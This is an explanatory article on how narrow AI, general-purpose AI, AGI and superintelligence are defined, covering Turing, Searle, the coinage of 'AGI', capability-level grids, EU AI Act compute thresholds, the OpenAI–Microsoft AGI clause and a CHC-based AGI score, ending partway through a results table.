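# Narrow AI, General-Purpose AI and Superintelligence: How They Are Defined and Why Reasoning Is Hard to Measure

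## What do the terms mean, and where did they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things people need intelligence to do. Researchers sort these machines roughly by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. *Narrow AI* does one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. *General-purpose AI* can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would match humans across most or all cognitive tasks, and *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) would far exceed humans across virtually all of them. These definitions leave open questions such as what counts as competent and which humans to compare against, and researchers, companies and legislators have answered them differently. The history of the terms adds to the confusion, since two people coined "AGI" independently,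 and "strong AI", which many writers use as a synonym for it, originally meant something else.

### The parts of an AI system

A *model* is a very large set of numbers, adjusted by training on data, that together turn an input into an output. The models behind today's chatbots are large language models, whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. A *system* is the model plus whatever its developer has added, such as standing instructions, a web browser or a place to run code. The *harness* is the software in the system that gives the model tasks and tools and stores its notes.

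Someone who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug uses all of these at once. The model writes intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, and proposes a change. The harness runs the altered program and returns the error message to the model, which tries again. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might contain a few hundred such bugs and score a system by the share it fixes.

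It is not obvious whether a label like "AGI" should apply to the model or to the whole system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its inner workings, its parts may be hard to separate, and the score of a model tested alone is a poor guide to the product that people will use. They concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness (the software and tools around it), as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

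### Turing's game and Good's machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to ask whether machines can think, but he believed that defining "think" by ordinary usage would reduce the question to an opinion poll. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he therefore replaced the question with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

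In Turing's imitation game, typed answers hide the players' bodies and voices, so the game tests intellectual ability separately from physical ability. It also tests breadth, because questions can come from "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess problem.

Turing admitted that the imitation game favours the human, since a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it does not resemble human thinking. He called this objection "a very strong one" but answered that nobody need worry about it if some machine can in fact play well. He meant a win to count as evidence, even though a loss would prove little. Later critics have mostly questioned what a win shows. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing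 Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that the game in practice often reveals how easy people are to fool, and that modern language models pass some versions of it. They reject it as a yardstick for AGI but keep Turing's approach of asking what a machine can do rather than whether it thinks.

The idea of superintelligence is nearly as old as Turing's game. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. His article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Later writers have set different thresholds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom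 (1997) described a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, while Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare it with large organisations of people.

### Searle's weak and strong AI

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle returned to the question of mind, which Turing had set aside, and distinguished *weak AI* from *strong AI*. Weak AI, to which Searle had no objection, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they help researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, that it understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them.

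The example being criticized was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give answers of this kind about restaurants.

Searle's counterargument is a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, some of the writing is a story with questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. Even if, with practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he still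 understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the first reply Searle considered, the person is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese. A defender can insist that the memorised program forms a second subsystem in the same head, and that this subsystem understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only evidence that the subsystem understands is that it produces the right answers.

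Searle's thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect, so no test of performance could separate strong AI from weak. The distinction also doesn't depend on the range of tasks a system can do. Schank's program was extremely narrow, yet Searle's opponents cited it as an example of machine understanding. If Searle is right, a machine that could do every office job in the world might understand nothing. "Narrow" and "weak" are therefore different properties, as are "general" and "strong", although writers often use the terms interchangeably.

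### Two origins of "AGI"

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, was mainly concerned with what molecular manufacturing would do to the military balance, and treated AI as a second technology with similar effects. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, meant by the phrase "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They would also be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and would be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The test was replacement: could the system take over from human brains in running a mine or planning a battle? Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious", so the earliest known definition of AGI already leaves Searle's question out. (Burnell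 and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a general theory of intelligence than it was.)

The phrase did not catch on from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broad, powerful AI, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls finding that title too controversial and emailing friends for suggestions. He explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but used it, and heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. The dates differ slightly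 between sources. Burnell and colleagues put Legg's suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007, while Goertzel puts the book in 2005.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel objected to "strong AI" because philosophers already used it in Searle's sense, and because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd and rather insulting word for programs like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. "General intelligence" also had a useful link to psychology, where the *g* factor, or general intelligence, is what IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still had doubts about the word "general", because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

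The book's own definition differs from Gubrud's, so people have disagreed about what AGI means since the term was first used. As Burnell and colleagues quote the book, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, solves complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was built. A machine that could do every job in a factory or an army but had no understanding of itself would meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

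"Narrow AI" became the standard opposite of general AI. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel offers a practical test: if the context or specification changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. Running on flexible hardware does not make a program general. A computer that plays chess and runs payroll is running two narrow programs. Turing had already explained that one digital computer can do the work of many special machines, provided that someone writes a new program for each job.

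### Breadth and performance

All the categories so far can be charted by breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them compared with people. Morris and colleagues built their classification on this grid, with narrow and general as the columns and performance levels as the rows. For the lowest level above "no AI", they compare a system with an unskilled person. For every higher level, they compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. The table places some familiar cases, and all but the late-2026 row follow their grid.

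| System | Breadth | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Narrow | Better than every human |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Narrow | Better than every human |
| Leading chatbots, September 2023 | General | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person on most tasks; level with a typical skilled adult on a few |
| Leading chatbots, late 2026 | General | Much higher than in 2023 and very uneven; overall level in dispute |
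| A hypothetical superintelligence | General | Better than every human |

Stockfish and a superintelligence are in the same row and differ only in breadth, so a superhuman score at one task is no evidence of superintelligence. The two chatbot rows share a column, but performance has changed from one to the other. Genewein and colleagues list feats of recent AI systems that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Nobody would now rate such systems as equal to an unskilled person at mathematics or coding. Their overall level is harder to determine, because in this scheme a system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, and it can be far above that level on some of them. Researchers call this unevenness a jagged profile.

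The grid has two weaknesses. First, its axes don't help decide what counts as AI. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), an article in Scientific American, describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, whereas Morris and colleagues put calculator software in a bottom row for things that are not AI. Second, the grid has only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also treats generality and performance as separate dimensions, objected to that two-way choice. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, they proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. This seems right, because a program that translates between a hundred languages is broader than a chess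 engine but much narrower than a chatbot, and fits neither column well.

### General-purpose AI is not AGI

General-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) have similar names but require different levels of performance. A general-purpose system does many distinct tasks competently, while an AGI would also match people across most or all of what people can do with their minds. A system can therefore be general-purpose and still fall well short of AGI. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" whether or not any model has reached human level.

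The similar names are largely responsible for one well-known dispute. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already AGIs, since they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but also wanted a standard of performance. By that standard, a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough depth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise requires both versatility and proficiency. The two sides saw much the same abilities in the same models, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied the term AGI to what most people would now call general-purpose AI. They chose the stronger label because they thought breadth was the hard part. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so, and Musser quotes him as saying,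 "We got AGI when we started to have language."

The same article reports a drift in the opposite direction. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. The question of consciousness is Searle's, and Gubrud had explicitly excluded it from his definition of AGI.

(A "general-purpose technology" is a different thing again. Economists use the phrase for inventions that keep improving, spread through the whole economy and prompt further inventions, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, and a system can be very general without having had any of those effects.)

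### What depends on the definitions

These definitions matter because investors value companies partly on how close they seem to AGI, some contracts change the parties' rights once AGI exists, and regulators need thresholds at which duties begin. In September 2026, according to Musser, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Some older definitions of AGI had already been met years earlier, while others required abilities that Astra still lacked.

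In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tried to show how much the answer to whether current systems are AGI depends on the definition. The paper tested one claim, that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require a set level of ability across a broad range of tasks, a human-like profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning of new skills. Under an economic definition, the result was indeterminate for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. The individual results should not carry much weight, because one researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a great deal since. The disagreement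 between definitions is more persuasive, because they measure different things and better systems alone would not make them agree.

Some of the organisations proposing these definitions stand to gain from how the terms are defined. Aguilera Briones does not think this makes a company's definition false, but compares it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Outsiders would want to check such a standard even if it were technically sound.

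## When is an AI system general-purpose rather than narrow?

A chess engine is clearly narrow and a chatbot clearly general-purpose, but many systems fall between them. For example, a program that only writes code does one kind of work, yet the code can serve almost any purpose. Researchers have not agreed on how many tasks a system must do to no longer count as narrow. The European Union has had to set a boundary anyway, because its AI Act places duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model".

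### The European definition

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping. It does not compare models with people. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the concept on what a model can do. Such models are typically trained on large amounts of data, but they don't have to be.

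Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Amendments to the Act that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

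The definition gives little help to a company with a borderline model, because it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, or whether translating into French and translating into German are distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Act provides no specific criteria for checking whether a model is general-purpose, and that it isn't feasible to list all the abilities such a model must have. The Commission therefore adopted a shortcut based mainly on how much computation was used in training.

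### The 10^23 threshold

Under the Commission's criterion, a model must have been trained using more than 10^23 (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) floating-point operations, and it must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. An A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, would need about 200,000 hours at half its top speed to do that many.

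For many large language models, a company can estimate training computation, usually called *compute*, with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The formula multiplies the size of the model by the amount it reads, so a small model can pass the threshold by reading more. One of the Commission's own examples has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, and at 7.5 × 10^22 it falls short. This is awkward, because the Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as having significant generality. The larger model seems to fit that description but misses the threshold,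 while the smaller one does the reverse.

The Commission originally proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the threshold to 10^23 after concluding that its examples below that level were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. That reason has nothing to do with whether the models were narrow, though it may be a sensible one for a regulator. When the final guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the new threshold and another 126 that might, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

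The condition on outputs is more clearly connected to breadth. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but includes them because they can produce many different kinds of picture.

A model that meets both parts of the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. A model can also fail the criterion and still be general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

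| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Writes songs from text prompts | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

(It is odd that the Commission thinks the image enhancer meets the criterion, since the model's input is an image and the criterion refers to turning text into images.)

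In four of the seven cases, the criterion misclassifies the model, and the Commission corrects the result by looking at what the model can do. The Commission picked these cases to illustrate exceptions, so they don't show how often the criterion fails. They do show that classification still depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, and that compute is a way of deciding which models to look at first. The guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

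### The 10^25 threshold

The Act has a second, higher compute threshold, which people sometimes confuse with the first. Article 51 creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers must also evaluate the models for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A model belongs to this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

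This higher threshold is about how advanced a model is, since the model must already be general-purpose. But it is also where the Act comes closest to measuring breadth directly. The Commission can place a model in the class even if it falls below 10^25, using criteria that include how many tasks the model can do without additional training and how well it can learn new, distinct ones (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria). These would suit the lower threshold too, but the Commission did not use them there because it wanted a check that even small companies could carry out easily. It says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

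The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, and the version of the Act that incorporates the July 2026 amendments keeps the same figure.

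### Definitions outside the EU

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "general-purpose AI" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It sets no compute threshold. This suits a scientific review, where experts can discuss borderline systems without deciding each developer's regulatory obligations. The 2024 interim edition used the term more broadly, also including models that could not yet perform a wide variety of tasks but that developers could adapt to do so.

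California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, uses training compute to identify frontier models, not to judge whether a model is general-purpose. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with a thousandth of that compute can still be a foundation model, but the law's duties for frontier developers don't apply to it. The 10^26 threshold is therefore closer in purpose to the EU's 10^25 threshold than to its 10^23 threshold.

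The California definition also refers to what the developer designed the model for, whereas the EU definition is based on what the model can do. The two could classify a model differently if a company trained it for one purpose and found that it was good at many others.

### What does compute have to do with breadth?

The best argument for using compute is that developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross a threshold. Tests of ability need a finished model, or at least a forecast of its results, as well as prior agreement on which tasks to test. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

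The argument that compute indicates breadth is weaker, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". A model's breadth comes from the variety of its training data. Learning to predict varied text requires learning something about law, cookery, programming and many other subjects, and more compute generally allows a model to learn more about them. But a company could spend 10^24 operations training a model on chess games alone and get a very good chess program that is still narrow. The condition on outputs partly makes up for this, since a model that generates language has usually trained on varied text. However, the speech transcriber in the Commission's examples also generates language, and it is narrow.

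Any fixed compute threshold will also probably become less accurate over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a future model could be as broad as today's with a fraction of the compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as developments that undermine compute thresholds. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to amend the systemic-risk threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

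The clearest difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent" model. The student acquires some of the parent's abilities with much less compute. By the formula above, training a student with one billion parameters on two trillion tokens generated by its parent takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, well below the 10^23 threshold. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards either threshold. Compute used to generate private training text counts towards the 10^25 threshold, but for the 10^23 threshold the Commission counts only computation that directly adjusts the model's own parameters. A student might therefore do a wide range of tasks and still look narrow if judged by its compute.

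The Commission could still classify such a student model as general-purpose, because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. But somebody would first have to notice and test it, and the reason for using compute was to avoid that work. Compute would be a poor definition of generality, but it seems reasonable as a first filter to help companies and regulators decide which models to examine.

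### Degrees of generality

Laws need a yes or no, since a company either has a duty or doesn't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* because forecasting a system's likely impact requires knowing *how* general it is. A very specialised system may cause serious problems in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt many sectors at once. A more general one can turn up in settings that nobody planned for, and could replace a wider range of workers. Their scale starts from zero, for a system that can do no task at all, and then has five degrees:

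| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that draw on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
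| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The EU's line would probably fall between G.2 and G.3. Driving involves many separate skills, such as reading signs and planning a route, but they all serve one kind of activity.

The middle step of the scale, G.3, is very wide. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record this difference in separate ratings for autonomy, goal complexity and effect on the world. Deciding when a system moves from G.3 to G.4 would also require a list of human cognitive domains, which the scale doesn't include. The scale also uses words like "mastery" and "successfully" but doesn't define how well a system must perform to meet them, so a system that was mediocre at everything would be hard to place.

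### Three hard cases

The Commission counts code as text, so a large enough model that only writes code meets its criterion. Whether such a model is really general-purpose depends on how one describes its tasks. Writing code is a single activity, but a tax calculator, a weather simulation and a website are different tasks, and the model has to know something about each subject. A model that only completes the line a programmer is typing seems narrow. One that turns requests in ordinary English into working programs for many purposes probably does "a wide range of distinct tasks". On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the line-completing model would be at G.2 at most, and the other could reach G.3.

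MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being told the rules. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists it as general-purpose AI, whereas the Commission's example of a model for chess or video games is narrow. The first classification may concern MuZero's learning method and the second a trained model. The method works for many games, but DeepMind trained MuZero separately on each one, and the copy trained on chess could not play Go. The Act applies to trained models, so each copy would be narrow. A single model that could play a hundred games would be harder to classify. It would be much broader than AlphaGo, but it would still fit the description of G.2, which mentions board games as an example of closely related tasks. It seems right to call it narrow unless its skills carry over to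 something other than games.

**A general model fine-tuned for one job.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes are significant, which usually means that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that. Even above the limit, the hospital would only have to document its own changes and the new data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

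The one-third rule determines who has the duties, but not whether the fine-tuned model is narrow. Fine-tuning often leaves most of a model's other abilities in place, so the hospital's model might still be able to write a poem if someone could ask it to. The interim International AI Safety Report counted such models as general-purpose for much the same reason. If the fine-tuning had removed every ability except summarising, a definition based on abilities would make the model narrow, however little compute the fine-tuning had used.

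The Act defines general-purpose AI systems separately from general-purpose models. A system is general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. If the hospital's software accepts only patient records and returns only summaries, it is a narrow system, even though it is built on a general-purpose model.

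## What must a system be able to do to count as AGI?

A system can be general-purpose without matching human performance on any task. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) add a standard of performance, but they differ in which tasks they use, which people they compare the system with, and whether it must work without supervision. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Some definitions produce exact scores, but those scores depend heavily on how their designers chose to combine the results.

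### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into breadth, which means being good at many kinds of work, and autonomy, which means doing the work without a person directing every step. A chatbot that gave excellent advice on running a warehouse but could not run one would fall short on autonomy.

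This definition is attractive because employers, not AI researchers, decide which work is valuable. But the charter doesn't explain how to measure "most", and the answer could depend on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages. The requirement can also change over time. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, and being good at it contributes less towards meeting the definition.

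It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The charter doesn't exclude it, so a system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer might still fail because it couldn't lay bricks or cook. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human. This standard is easier to meet than the charter's because it excludes physical work and requires a system only to match humans, not outperform them.

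GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a test of its definition. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, these are one-off tasks rather than whole jobs held over months. A system could therefore get a high score without being able to hold a job in any of the 44 occupations.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

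For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Fortune (2024) quotes a company rule that excluded AGI systems from Microsoft's licence. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim.

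OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, on an unpublished 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the requirement that systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. That version is less absurd, since a narrow but lucrative advertising program would not have qualified. It would still have excluded a fully human-level system that earned little because competitors had equally good ones.

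In October 2025, a new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. The agreement also made a declaration of AGI less consequential, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they reached AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would still end when the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder points out that two months before the agreement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

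The latest revision seems to have ended the arrangement. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Tech Trenches, via the news site Axios). Altman's (2026) *Our principles*, published the day before the April announcement, restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

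Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried using a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel of experts to decide whether AGI had been reached, then stopped making their payments depend on AGI. This is some evidence that the charter's definition is hard to apply, but it isn't conclusive, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. The immediate reason, according to The Information, was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service.

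### Levels instead of a finishing line

In the grid of breadth and performance described earlier, Morris and colleagues divide performance into six levels so that nobody has to set a single point at which a system becomes AGI. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of adults with the relevant skill.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example, 2023 | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
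| No AI | None | Calculator software | Paid crowds of people answering questions online |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

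Morris and colleagues call every general system from the "emerging" level upwards some kind of AGI, so ChatGPT was already "emerging AGI" in 2023. That label sounds more impressive than the standard the table sets for it. They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

The grid is easy to misread because leading language models appear in it twice. It classes them as emerging AGI across the full range of tasks, and as competent *narrow* AI for a few tasks, such as writing short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the second classification, which gives the impression that Morris and colleagues denied current systems any level of AGI.

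Nobody can work out a system's level from this grid of percentiles alone. Scientific American notes that the grid doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many tasks a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to measure the skill of the people in the comparison. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

### Does AGI have to act on its own?

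The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues treat it separately from their levels. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. Such a system could run a company or do original research without help or oversight. In the essay's weaker grades, a "human-competitive" system performs tasks at an average human level, and an "expert-competitive" one does most tasks as well as an expert but has limited autonomy.

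The argument for including autonomy is that it changes how a system affects the people around it. Aguirre compares the chatbots of early 2025 to a smart temporary worker who makes the user more productive. If a system can work without supervision, an employer may no longer need that user. But autonomy depends partly on permission. A hospital might require a doctor to approve everything its AI does, and it would be strange if that rule changed whether the software counted as AGI. The requirement makes more sense if it concerns what a system could do when its owner allows it to act.

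Aguirre also rejects the idea of a single "human level". People differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, and an AI may be far above them in some respects and well below them in others. Requiring top expert performance in every area avoids choosing an average person as the standard, but no individual has ever met that requirement. Full AGI in this sense has the combined abilities of a large group of the best experts.

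### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, requires a system to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This means the abilities that educated individuals often have, not the combined knowledge of all of them.

To turn this into a test, Hendrycks and his co-authors started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. In CHC theory, general intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow this scheme.

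Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", in which 100% means AGI. The table gives their results as percentages of each ability.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 60% | 100% |
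| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 40% |
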